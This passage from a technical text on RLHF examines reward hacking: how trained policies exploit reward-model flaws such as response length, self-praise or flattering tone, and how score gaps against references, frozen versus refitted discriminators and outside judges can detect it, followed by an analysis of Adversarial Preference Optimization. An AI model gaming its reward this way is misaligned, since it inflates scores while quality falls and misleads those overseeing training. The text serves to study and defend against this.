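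In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, a negative gap accompanied a real improvement in some policies and a serious failure in others. The references were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to these references 61% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter policy's about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. A reward model that scored these policies above the references was therefore right. The researchers also trained a range of policies against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, people's preference for the policy fell further and further below the reward model's prediction, until the predictions ran opposite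 to people's judgements.

A gap that widens under a frozen reward model also deserves attention, because it means the policy's scores are falling. In one of Fu and colleagues' PPO runs with Gemma2-9B, the score rose while quality fell between about 1,500 and 2,500 steps. Then the score collapsed and the win rate dropped to zero. In such a run, the gap measured against fixed references would first close or reverse and then widen again, and someone watching only for reversals could mistake the widening for a recovery.

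### Frozen and updated reward models

On a fixed set of prompts, a frozen reward model gives the reference answers the same scores throughout the run. The gap is therefore a constant minus the policy's score, so its trend shows nothing that the policy's score doesn't already show. The references do show when the policy starts to score higher than answers that somebody had reason to trust.

Retraining the reward model changes what the score gap measures. Each round of retraining raises the references' scores relative to those of the policy's recent responses, using whatever differences the model can detect. The new gap therefore reflects how easily the two kinds of response can still be told apart. Suppose someone retrains the reward model after update 1,000 in the invented run, and the gap moves from −1.1 to 0.6. The policy is the same before and after retraining, so the 1.7-point increase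 does not mean that its responses got worse.

The updated model's gap may stay near the same value for the whole run if the policy improves steadily and retraining keeps up with it, but also if quality stagnates. An updated reward model is therefore better for finding new differences from the references, and a frozen one is better for tracking the policy on a constant scale. Keeping a frozen copy of the original model requires few extra resources and allows both measurements.

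A poor reward model can also produce a wide gap, because the differences that separate references from policy responses need not concern quality. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained discriminators to separate answers by GPT-5.1 from answers by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. The discriminators reached AUCs of 0.83 and 0.91 on new answers for two audiences. But when the researchers used the same scores to choose the best of 16 answers from the smaller model, the chosen answer beat a random one only 58% of the time. They suspect the 16 answers were too alike. In a control where GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with special instructions and one without, the AUC was 0.68. Some of the original separation may therefore reflect which model wrote the answer.

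### A length shortcut, with and without refitting

The same paper gives an unusually clear test of frozen against updated scores. Its method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), uses reference responses but no preference pairs. As in GAIL, the reward comes from a discriminator. PARED's reward is the logarithm of the discriminator's estimated probability that the policy's response is a reference.

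The discriminator receives only eight named features, not the text itself: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the proportions of five automatically extracted topics, and the length in tokens. It is a logistic model of these features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. This lets a reader look up why a response scored well.

Wiliński and colleagues took 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues and had GPT-5.1 answer each one twice, once for adults and once for children. They fine-tuned the small open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the resulting 4,000 references, then trained it with GRPO for 1,250 steps. Each audience had its own discriminator. In one run, these stayed frozen after the initial fit. In the other, after a short warm-up, the researchers refitted them before scoring each new batch.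 They gave half the weight in each refit to the original data and half to policy responses from the last 30 steps and the references for the same prompts.

With frozen discriminators, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the references averaged 532. The AUC on held-out prompts fell to 0.076 (0.094 for adults and 0.057 for children), so a reference outscored a policy response in about one random pairing in thirteen. With refitting, the average response grew from 553 to 648 tokens and the AUC stayed near chance, at about 0.54.

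The coefficients explain the difference. For adults, the frozen discriminator had positive weights on both length and its square. If a response grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens and nothing else changes, those two terms alone multiply its predicted odds of being a reference by about ten. The full effect varies because the formula also includes products of length with other features, some of which raise the odds while others lower them. The fitted formula had no limit beyond which a response counted as too long. Refitting corrected this by adding overlong policy responses to the data as examples of non-references.

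A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared each trained policy with the original Qwen model on 400 held-out prompts per audience. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers left out pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted. The win rates were:

| Policy before GRPO | Features | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on references | All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned on references | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
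| Original model | All eight | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original model | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Fine-tuning alone had reached 79.0%. Reinforcement learning against the frozen discriminators therefore undid much of what the policy had already learned, while refitting the discriminators improved on fine-tuning. In a direct comparison, the policy from the refitted run beat the one from the frozen run 84.2% of the time.

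Without the length feature, the two schedules nearly tie. Most of refitting's advantage therefore came from stopping the policy from exploiting length, and deleting the feature worked about as well. (The results with and without length come from separate rounds of judging, so small differences between them mean little.) But deleting a feature requires knowing which one the policy exploits, and an ordinary reward model has no list of named features. Refitting doesn't require this knowledge, as long as the discriminator can represent how the policy's new behavior differs from the references.

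Freezing the discriminators also does not always cause the reversal. When GRPO started from the original model, the frozen discriminators' AUCs stayed above 0.5, at 0.57 and 0.66, and length did not grow out of control. A direct comparison of the policies trained against frozen and refitted discriminators was inconclusive, as the refitted one won 53.4% of the time.

The policy's responses can differ from the references even when the AUC is near 0.5. For this kind of discriminator, giving every response a probability of one half is the best possible fit exactly when the averages of the 44 terms match between the two sets. The texts can still differ in any way the features leave out. The policy's responses improved during the refitted run, but they did not become more like the references even in the features. A broader statistical measure of the distance between the two distributions tripled,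 from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the AUC barely moved.

When GRPO started from an original model, a falling AUC under refitting did accompany real gains. For Qwen, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.68 on the dialogue prompts and from 0.72 to 0.64 on a second dataset, and the policies won 72.1% and 71.7% of comparisons, respectively. For Gemma 3 4B, both the AUC and quality barely changed: the AUC went from 0.81 to 0.80, and the policy won 51.7% of comparisons. Three runs are too few to establish a rule.

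The main comparison between frozen and refitted discriminators also relies on single training runs, one automated judge and references from a language model. The judge's possible bias toward long answers is less worrying than usual here, because it would have favoured the frozen run. A bigger limitation is that PARED scores resemblance to references instead of predicting human preferences. The experiment is good evidence that a reversed AUC can accompany reward hacking, but it does not show how often a reversal would be a false alarm with a Bradley-Terry reward model.

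### Other alarms

Most training runs already track the KL distance from the reference policy. This needs no reference responses, but like the KL penalty, it doesn't measure whether a change in the policy is an improvement. The survey by Wang and colleagues points out that a policy can adopt a rewarded habit, such as a flattering tone, with little increase in KL, so serious reward hacking can occur under a strict KL limit. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues more broadly that the score and KL curves usually shown on a training dashboard can both look normal while quality falls. The score gap from a frozen model only partly addresses this problem, since it is the same score curve with a fixed point of comparison added.

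Another warning sign is a rise in responses that the reward model represents in an unusual way. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to compress each response into a short vector, keeping only what helps predict preferences. They then measured how far each new vector lay from those of the starting policy's responses, allowing for the normal spread in each direction. If the vectors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.01 flags about 1% of ordinary responses, so a much larger share is a warning. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking appeared as outliers. The method needs no reference responses, but it requires this kind of reward model and might also flag a good response of an entirely new kind.

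Only a judge outside the training loop measures quality at all directly, and human judges are expensive. Language models can replace them reasonably well for estimating a policy's overall win rate. In the paper by Fu and colleagues, two authors judged 200 pairs and gave the trained policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, while GPT-5-nano gave it 68.5%. On individual pairs, the two authors agreed with each other 78% of the time and with the model about 75% of the time.

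However, an automated judge can share the bias that the policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a reward. One language model scored each response against a list of criteria, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found a chosen feature, such as self-praise. A four-billion-parameter policy trained to follow instructions scored 23.7 on a strict test of that skill when trained with the self-praise bonus, and 33.3 when trained without any bonus. Yet on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with a language model as judge, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. An outside check should therefore use a different judge from the one behind the reward and test the skill that training was meant to improve.

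### A monitoring procedure

These signals complement one another well enough to suggest a procedure. Researchers have tried several parts of it separately, but none of the experiments above tested the whole procedure.

1. **Set aside prompts.** Reserve a few hundred prompts with reference responses, and use them for neither reward model training nor policy training. Fu and colleagues evaluated on 256 prompts and Wiliński and colleagues on 400 per audience. With 400 judged pairs, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five points either way.

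2. **Test the references.** Before training, have people compare the references with the starting policy's answers, without knowing which is which. If they do not clearly prefer the references, a reversal will mean little. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* simply assumed that GPT-4's answers were good enough for its seven-billion-parameter policies, which was plausible in 2023. As policies improve, the references need testing again. This step is inference, but the Reddit summaries are a strong argument for it.

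3. **Keep a frozen copy of the reward model.** At each checkpoint, use it to record the mean gap, the pairwise rate and the average predicted probability that the policy's response beats the reference. Record response length and the KL distance alongside them. It is worth splitting the results by type of prompt, since a reversal on medical questions can disappear in an average dominated by small talk.

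4. **Compare predictions with outside judgements.** In the invented run, the reward model after 1,000 updates predicts that the policy's response will win about 75% of the time. If judges put the figure at 72%, the policy has overtaken its references and the reversal is good news. If they put it at 40%, the reward model is badly wrong about the policy's current responses. Stiennon and colleagues made this comparison with human labellers, though to study reward hacking after the event and not to control a run. At the prices that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, 400 comparisons cost about $520 from people and less than $10 from a language model, so a sensible compromise is to use the model at every checkpoint and people at a few. Where answers have a key, as in mathematics, the check is cheaper still. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared rewards with true correctness on all 25,600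 responses in a training run, and the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps.

5. **Require two signals before retraining.** One workable rule is to pause when the predicted and judged win rates differ by more than ten points at two checkpoints in a row, and a reading of high-scoring responses turns up a habit that was rare at the start. The ten points are a guess that allows for sampling error. The demand for two signals follows the work on planted biases, in which Wang and colleagues dated the onset of reward hacking to the first step at which both the excess reward and the share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature passed a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds. For one bias the choice moved the onset by only four steps, and for another by 142. They also knew which feature to look for, which a real monitor does not. Onsets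 ranged from step 68 to step 478, so checks every few hundred steps could miss the start of the trouble.

6. **Read early and late responses side by side.** A single response can look perfectly fluent when the habit is visible only across checkpoints. In the same experiments, an automated agent that compared checkpoints, without access to the planted bonuses, dated the onset to within 20 steps on average over six runs. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six.

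7. **Retrain on recent responses and restart the measurements.** Go back to the last checkpoint that passed the outside check, retrain the reward model on references paired with the policy's recent responses, and test it on preference pairs kept out of training. Good accuracy on those pairs is necessary but may not predict how well a reward model works in use, as Liu, Xu and colleagues warn in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). The new model has its own scale, so its first gap starts a new series and does not continue the old one. The PARED experiment supports refitting on recent responses, but it refitted on a fixed schedule. Whether waiting for an alarm works as well is untested.

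## The two-player objective and its alternating updates

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (APO), by Pengyu Cheng and seven co-authors, retrains the reward model in every round, whether or not the score gap indicates a problem. It needs no human comparisons beyond the original ones, but it does need a reference response for each of a set of prompts, and a good reference costs much more to produce than a comparison.

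### The objective

APO is a game over one quantity, the policy's mean score minus the references' mean score:

$$\min_{r}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim P_{\mathrm{gold}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big[P(y\succ\tilde y\mid x)\,\|\,Q_r(y\succ\tilde y\mid x)\big]<\eta_2, \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]<\eta_1$$

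Here $P_{\mathrm{gold}}$ is the distribution of the reference responses. The difference is the negative of the score gap, so maximizing over the policy narrows the gap and minimizing over the reward model widens it.

The constraint with $\eta_1$ limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. It is the usual KL penalty written as a constraint, with a fixed limit in place of the weight β.

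The constraint with $\eta_2$ keeps the reward model's predictions close to the human comparisons. $P$ is the true probability that people prefer response $y$ to response $\tilde y$, and $Q_r$ is the reward model's prediction of it, $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))$. The divergence between them is zero when they agree. If 80% of people prefer $y$, a prediction of 50% gives a divergence of 0.19 nats and a prediction of 99% gives 0.43. The constraint therefore prevents the reward model from widening the gap in a way that makes it badly wrong about the pairs people judged.

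KL divergence is not symmetric, and the first argument in each constraint is the distribution that the samples come from. This is $\pi$ in the policy's constraint, because the policy generates its own samples, and $P$ in the other, because the human labels are samples from $P$.

As written, the inner maximum finds the best policy for each candidate reward model, and the outer minimum picks the reward model under which that policy does worst against the references. GANs and GAIL instead put the generator or policy on the outside. The order makes no difference in an idealised setting with finitely many possible responses. There, the objective is linear in both the policy's probabilities and the scores, and both constraints describe convex sets, so a standard minimax theorem gives the same value either way. APO can therefore also be read as training for the worst reward consistent with the data.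 When the policy and reward model are neural networks, the objective does not have this convexity in their weights.

### The reward-model step

For this step the policy stays fixed. Its KL constraint does not involve the reward model, so it drops out. The trainer takes the prompts that have references, samples responses $y_s$ from the current policy, and pairs each with the reference $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the same prompt. The objective is now to maximise the average of

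$$r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})-r(x,y_s)$$

over these new pairs. Each reference acts as the preferred response and each sample as the rejected one. Nobody compares the two, so the label is an assumption about the references.

Maximising the raw difference is risky because it has no upper limit. The human comparisons constrain scores only for responses similar to those people judged, and the references may not be among them. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Their method, SPIN, trains a language model to distinguish human-written responses from those of its previous version. They note that if the objective were the raw difference, continued training would send the scores of generated responses towards minus infinity, so they use the logistic loss instead. *Aligning Large Language Models with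 Human Feedback* (2026) describes this loss as common in practice.

Applied to a difference between two scores, the logistic loss is the Bradley-Terry loss. APO makes the same substitution, for the sake of stability:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{APO}})=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})-r(x,y_s)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{APO}}$ is the set of new pairs. With the raw reward difference as the loss, the gradient with respect to the reward gap has the same magnitude for every pair. With the Bradley-Terry loss, its magnitude is 0.62 when the sample's reward is 0.5 above the reference's and 0.05 when it is 3 below, so most of the correction goes to pairs where the sample still scores well relative to the reference.

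The push never quite reaches zero, however, and the reference wins in every new pair. A reward model that can separate references from samples perfectly could always lower the loss by moving their scores further apart. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem for ordinary preference pairs in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one response always wins, the best-fitting scores are infinitely far apart, and no KL penalty, however strong, keeps the losing response in the policy. They argue that RLHF mostly escapes this because real reward models are underfitted. APO also depends on underfitting, and its reward models train for only one pass through the data at a low learning rate.

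The human comparisons still have to come back in. A Lagrange multiplier $\beta_2$ turns the constraint into a penalty, $\beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,Q_r]$, which expands to

$$\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,Q_r]=\mathbb{E}_P[\log P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\log Q_r]$$

The first term depends only on people's preferences, so training the reward model cannot change it. The second, estimated from the original preference pairs $\mathcal{D}_P$, is the Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs. The complete loss is therefore

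$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{APO}}(r)=\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{APO}})+\beta_2\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_P)$$

In practice, the constraint means keeping the original pairs in the training data. The experimenter chooses $\beta_2$ directly instead of setting the limit $\eta_2$.

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* reports that $\beta_2$ has to be fairly large to prevent overfitting to the new pairs, and attributes this to there being fewer of them, since references are expensive. But in its experiments the new pairs outnumbered the human comparisons by about four to one. About 20,000 prompts each supplied one human comparison and one reference, and the released code draws four samples per prompt, which makes about 80,000 new pairs. A large $\beta_2$ may instead be needed because the new pairs are repetitive. Four of them share each reference, and the reward model could rank most of them correctly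 by recognizing a single habit of whoever wrote the references. The released training command sets `apo_loss_coeff` to 0.1. If this coefficient multiplies the loss on the new pairs, as its name suggests, it corresponds to a $\beta_2$ of about 10.

### One update in numbers

Suppose a reference scores 1.0 and the policy's response to the same prompt scores 1.5. The gap is −0.5, and the loss on the pair is −log σ(−0.5), or 0.97. If training raises the gap to +0.5, the loss falls to 0.47.

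The same network also scores the original pairs, which limits how far it can lower the sample's score. Suppose the sample scored higher only because it was longer, and the reward model can correct this only by taking a point off every answer with that much extra length. In one original pair, the annotator preferred an answer that was longer by the same amount, and the reward model scores that answer 1.0 higher than the other. Taking the point off removes that lead and raises the pair's loss from 0.31 to 0.69. With $\beta_2$ = 1, the combined loss still falls, from 1.29 to 1.17. With $\beta_2$ = 2, it would rise from 1.60 to 1.86, and the correction that minimizes it is only 0.13 points.

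Across a whole dataset, annotators disagree. Suppose longer answers won 73% of such original pairs, which is exactly what a lead of 1.0 predicts. The correction that minimises the combined average loss is then:

| $\beta_2$ | Points taken off longer answers | Reference minus sample | Predicted win rate of longer answers in the original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 | −0.50 | 73% |
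| 10 | 0.27 | −0.23 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 58% |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.81 | 42% |

At $\beta_2 = 1$, the reward model predicts that people prefer shorter answers, which contradicts the human data. At $\beta_2 = 10$, it stays close to the human data, but the policy's long answer still scores higher than the reference.

The conflict arises because this reward model scores responses only by length. A reward model with separate features for padding and useful detail could lower the sample's score without changing the scores of the original pair. The original pairs therefore limit only changes that also affect responses like the ones people judged. A new feature that never appears in the human data can take almost any weight.

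### The policy step and the full loop

Once the reward model is fixed again, the references' mean score is a constant, so the policy update becomes the standard RLHF problem of maximising the policy's score within a KL limit. Any method that uses a reward model can perform this update. The APO experiments used rejection sampling, RRHF and DPO, but omitted PPO because online sampling was too slow for the available computing power.

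The full loop is:

```
Fixed throughout:
    D_P       human preference pairs
    D_gold    prompts with reference responses
    D_Q       other prompts, for training the policy
    π_ref     reference policy

For each round:

    REWARD-MODEL STEP (policy π frozen)
        D_APO = empty set
        for each prompt x and reference y_ref in D_gold:
            sample y_1, ..., y_S from π
            add (x, preferred = y_ref, rejected = y_s) to D_APO,
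                for s = 1, ..., S
        train r on  loss(D_APO) + β2 * loss(D_P)

    POLICY STEP (reward model r frozen)
        for each prompt x in D_Q:
            sample y_1, ..., y_S from π
            score every sample with r
        update π on the scored samples
            (rejection sampling, RRHF, DPO or PPO)
```

Each round therefore needs two fresh sets of samples from the policy, one to train the reward model and one for the policy to learn from. The two sets use prompts from separate pools, about 20,000 and 66,000 in the experiments, so the reward model never trains on the prompts it later scores. The references and human pairs stay the same in every round. The main version of APO trains each new reward model from the same pretrained base model, while a variant continues from the previous round's reward model.

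Some policy steps, such as rejection sampling, do not enforce the KL limit because their loss does not include the reference policy. If the policy learned to imitate the best of four samples perfectly, it would move at most 0.64 nats per round. With a fixed reward model, three such rounds would be equivalent to picking the best of 64 samples, which would put the policy about 3.2 nats from where it started. Under rejection sampling, only the number of rounds and the amount of fine-tuning limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

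### Why take turns?

The argument for alternating the updates is that the policy can exploit an error in the reward model only until the next reward-model step. In the egg-boiling example, the human pairs contained no padded answers, yet at β = 1/3 padded answers made up 43.5% of the trained policy's output. A thousand samples from that policy would add about 435 padded answers, all labelled as rejected, to the training data for the next reward-model step.

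Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) note in *Wasserstein GAN* that the best generator against a fixed discriminator puts all its output on the points the discriminator scores highest. They say this is why a generator can collapse when its discriminator is out of date.

In a GAN, the discriminator corresponds to the reward model and the generator to the policy. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected training the discriminator to its optimum before each generator update because this would take too much computation and overfit a finite dataset. They argue that a few discriminator updates per generator update keep the discriminator near its optimum, as long as the generator changes slowly. They used one discriminator update per generator update, and Arjovsky and colleagues used five. APO alternates far less often, training each model for a whole epoch while the other stays fixed.

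Alternating updates do not guarantee that the two models converge. For example, a reward model might have one adjustable number $w$, the points it gives for each extra unit of length, and a policy might have one adjustable number $p$, the amount by which its responses are longer than the references. APO's objective is then $w \times p$, and neither model changes once both numbers are zero. In this example, $w$ starts at 1 and $p$ at 0, and each round subtracts half of $p$ from $w$ and then adds half of the new $w$ to $p$. The responses are about one unit too long after three rounds and about one unit too short after nine, and the cycle repeats roughly every twelve rounds. If both models update at the same time, each using the other's old value, the swings grow by 12% a round.

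A penalty on the policy can damp the cycle. For example, a penalty that pulls $p$ back towards zero with a strength of 0.4 shrinks the swings by about 11% a round. A KL penalty has this form when lengths are normally distributed and the reference policy's average length matches that of the references. So the policy's KL constraint in APO can damp the cycle as well as keep the text fluent, and its strength may determine whether the process converges.

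The formal guarantees for such games rest on assumptions that APO only partly meets. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator converges to the data distribution if both models have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the generator's distribution changes by sufficiently small amounts. The proof assumes that training adjusts this distribution directly, but real training adjusts network weights. They acknowledge that they have no guarantee in that case and rely on how well such networks work in practice.

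APO's written objective does not ensure small policy steps either. Its KL constraint measures the distance from the starting model, and two policies within that limit can be far from each other. Ho and Ermon limit each policy step in GAIL by its KL divergence from the previous policy, so that noise in the gradient does not change the policy too much. SPIN also penalizes distance from the previous version. In the APO experiments, only the learning rate limited the step size. It fell from 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the first round to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the second and 9 × 10⁻⁷ in the third.

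APO also needs the references to be better than the policy's responses. A GAN does not need this because its goal is to reproduce the data. If a policy response is better than its reference, APO still uses it as the rejected response in the next round. Only the human pairs can then stop the reward model from learning to prefer the worse response.

### Compared with a Wasserstein GAN

APO's objective has the same form as that of a Wasserstein GAN, with the reward model as the critic. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* notes that the score gap still does not measure the distance between the policy's responses and the references, because the reward model is not constrained to be Lipschitz.

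The link between scores and distance comes from the Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, which Arjovsky and colleagues use to define their critic:

$$W(P_{\mathrm{gold}},\pi)=\sup_{\|f\|_L\le 1}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_{\mathrm{gold}}}[f(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)]$$

The supremum is the largest difference that any permitted function $f$ can achieve. Changing the Lipschitz limit from 1 to $K$ multiplies it by $K$. Without a limit, it is infinite whenever the two distributions differ.

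In APO, the human comparisons fix the scale of the scores, which is part of what a Lipschitz limit does. If 73% of people prefer one response, a score difference of 1.0 fits exactly, and doubling the scores would change the prediction to 88% and raise the loss by 0.08 nats. But the comparisons fix the scale only near the human data, whereas a Lipschitz limit applies everywhere.

A Lipschitz limit may not suit text, because it presupposes a sensible distance between inputs. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" may be as close as two texts can get and still deserve very different scores. The limit is hard to enforce even for images. Arjovsky and colleagues call their own method, weight clipping, "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, Lipschitz control often stabilises training, but does not make the problem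 convex or guarantee that the critic has found the best function.

APO's main practical drawback is that it lacks a usable measure of progress. Arjovsky and colleagues found that their critic's estimate of the distance closely tracked image quality. APO's gap comes from a different reward model in each round and can't be read as a measure of progress in the same way.

### Compared with GAIL

APO's references play the part of GAIL's expert, but GAIL's discriminator outputs a probability and APO's reward model an unlimited score. The closer relative is an older family of methods called apprenticeship learning, whose objective Ho and Ermon write in terms of a cost $c$:

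$$\min_{\pi}\max_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c]$$

Substituting $c=-r$ turns the expression into the score gap. The result is APO's game with the order of the two players swapped and without the tie to human preferences.

That tie changes the game's goal. Ho and Ermon prove that if the cost can be any function and the policy receives an entropy bonus, the resulting policy matches the expert's behaviour exactly. A language model trained this way would reproduce the references, including their quirks and mistakes. They also show that restricting the cost can produce a policy that differs from the expert's. This is a defect for imitation, but in APO the human comparisons make the restriction useful.

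When the APO researchers removed the human pairs from the reward model's loss, its accuracy on human preferences fell so far that they judged it too poor to train a policy. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides less direct evidence. It applies the same objective to subtitle translation, with the KL limit on the policy but no constraint on the reward model, which is trained only to score a stronger translator's output above the policy's. Training was unstable from round to round, so the researchers had the reward model also predict BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation. They also mixed in the policy's outputs from earlier rounds, which APO does not do. They suspect that the instability comes from the huge number of possible translations, so the missing constraint may not be the only cause.

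### The claimed identity with ΨPO

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* also presents its reward-model loss as a special case of ΨPO, a general objective from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$$

Here $\mu$ is a fixed source of comparison responses, $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function, and $\tau$ weights the KL penalty. The APO paper takes the references as $\mu$ and the logarithm as $\Psi$. If we omit the penalty and write $g$ for $r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})-r(x,y_s)$, these choices give $\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(-g)]$. The paper then equates this with its own loss, $-\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(g)]$.

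These are different functions. At a gap of 0.5, the ΨPO expression is −0.97 and the loss is 0.47. Reversing a sign does not repair the equation, because

$$\log\sigma(-g)=\log\sigma(g)-g$$

and the extra $g$ varies from pair to pair. The two expressions also belong to different players. In ΨPO, training changes the policy while people's preferences stay fixed. In APO's loss, training changes the reward model while the policy stays fixed.

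GANs have a similar pair of objectives. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the generator to maximise log D instead of minimising log(1 − D) so that it would keep learning against a confident discriminator. A policy trained to increase APO's reward-model loss would similarly get a very small gradient when it was far behind, only 0.05 at a gap of 3. Under the ΨPO expression, the gradient at that gap would be 0.95. APO actually trains the policy to maximise the score directly, so the gradient is 1 at every gap.

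A different choice of Ψ correctly links APO to ΨPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ turns ΨPO into the standard RLHF objective, because the log-odds of winning equal the difference between the two scores. With the references as $\mu$, the average of that difference is the quantity in APO's game, and APO's policy step maximises it over the policy. The mistaken identity doesn't affect the algorithm, since neither of its two steps depends on it.

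## What the first experiments with alternating updates found

The 2023 experiments in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* are now mostly of historical interest, because they used seven-billion-parameter language models that were far weaker than models of that size are today. The most useful experiments are the ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time.

### Data, references and judges

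The comparisons came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, which also supplied prompts for PARED. After cleaning, the training set had about 86,000 preference pairs, split almost evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained the reward model on 20,000 pairs. They used only the prompts from the other 66,000 to train the policy, and kept 10,000 of those 66,000 comparisons as a validation set. The test set had another 4,700 pairs.

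The researchers started with two policies. Alpaca is Stanford's instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, and the researchers made Alpaca-2 by applying the same recipe to LLaMA-2. They trained each policy with rejection sampling, RRHF and DPO, using four sampled responses per prompt.

The researchers asked GPT-4 to continue each of the 20,000 conversations and used its replies as references. About 5,000 requests failed because the conversations broke OpenAI's content rules, and the researchers filled these gaps with a few stock refusals of their own. When GPT-4 replied with a bare refusal, they asked it "why?" to get a reason. For the 1,700 prompts that still had no answer, they used the better reply from the original dataset. Up to a quarter of the references were therefore copies of the stock refusals, which a reward model can learn to recognise without learning anything about quality.

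Two separately trained reward models scored the finished policies. The HH grader learned from all 86,000 training comparisons. The mixed grader learned from those and two other preference datasets, one built from GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4 also compared pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders, and people judged answers to 100 of the test prompts.

### A more accurate reward model

Accuracy here is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the annotator's choice higher. Calibration error measures how far the model's predicted win probabilities are from the actual win rates. If it gives each reply in a group a 70% chance of winning and 65% of them win, the error for that group is 0.05.

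| Reward model | Source of policy samples | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| APO, round 1 | Alpaca | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| APO, round 2 | Alpaca after round 1 | 67.1% | 0.025 |
| APO, round 3 | Alpaca after round 2 | 67.6% | 0.031 |
| HH grader | None | 72.3% | 0.010 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The second and third rounds added 0.3 and 0.5 points on the test set, less than the margin of error of about 1.3 points for an accuracy near 67% on 4,700 pairs. Validation accuracy also rose, from 66.0% to 66.3% and then 66.7%, so the later gains may be real, but they are small.

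The baseline was easy to beat because it had little training. One pass through 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 is only about 310 updates, and the released training script warms up the learning rate over the first 100. The HH grader shows how much the baseline could improve. The references and samples added about 40% of the accuracy that another 66,000 human comparisons would have added.

APO is meant to keep the reward model accurate as the policy's responses change, but the responses in the test set came from Anthropic's 2022 models. A gain on this test set is evidence that the reward model improved in general, but little evidence of its accuracy on Alpaca's responses by the third round. Measuring that would have required new human comparisons of Alpaca's responses.

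The worse calibration probably did little harm in these experiments. Rejection sampling, RRHF and DPO depend only on which response scored higher, so doubling every score would leave their training data unchanged. PPO also uses the size of the scores, so worse calibration could harm it more.

### Policies trained with and without APO

After one round, the policies trained with APO's reward model scored higher than those trained with the baseline in all six pairings:

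| Starting model | Method | HH grader, baseline | HH grader, APO | Mixed grader, baseline | Mixed grader, APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Rejection sampling | 1.204 | 1.251 | 1.546 | 1.610 |
| Alpaca | RRHF | 1.338 | 1.543 | 1.719 | 1.988 |
| Alpaca | DPO | 1.842 | 1.916 | 2.345 | 2.614 |
| Alpaca-2 | Rejection sampling | 1.231 | 1.267 | 1.582 | 1.623 |
| Alpaca-2 | RRHF | 1.746 | 1.813 | 2.201 | 2.302 |
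| Alpaca-2 | DPO | 1.921 | 2.085 | 2.445 | 2.633 |

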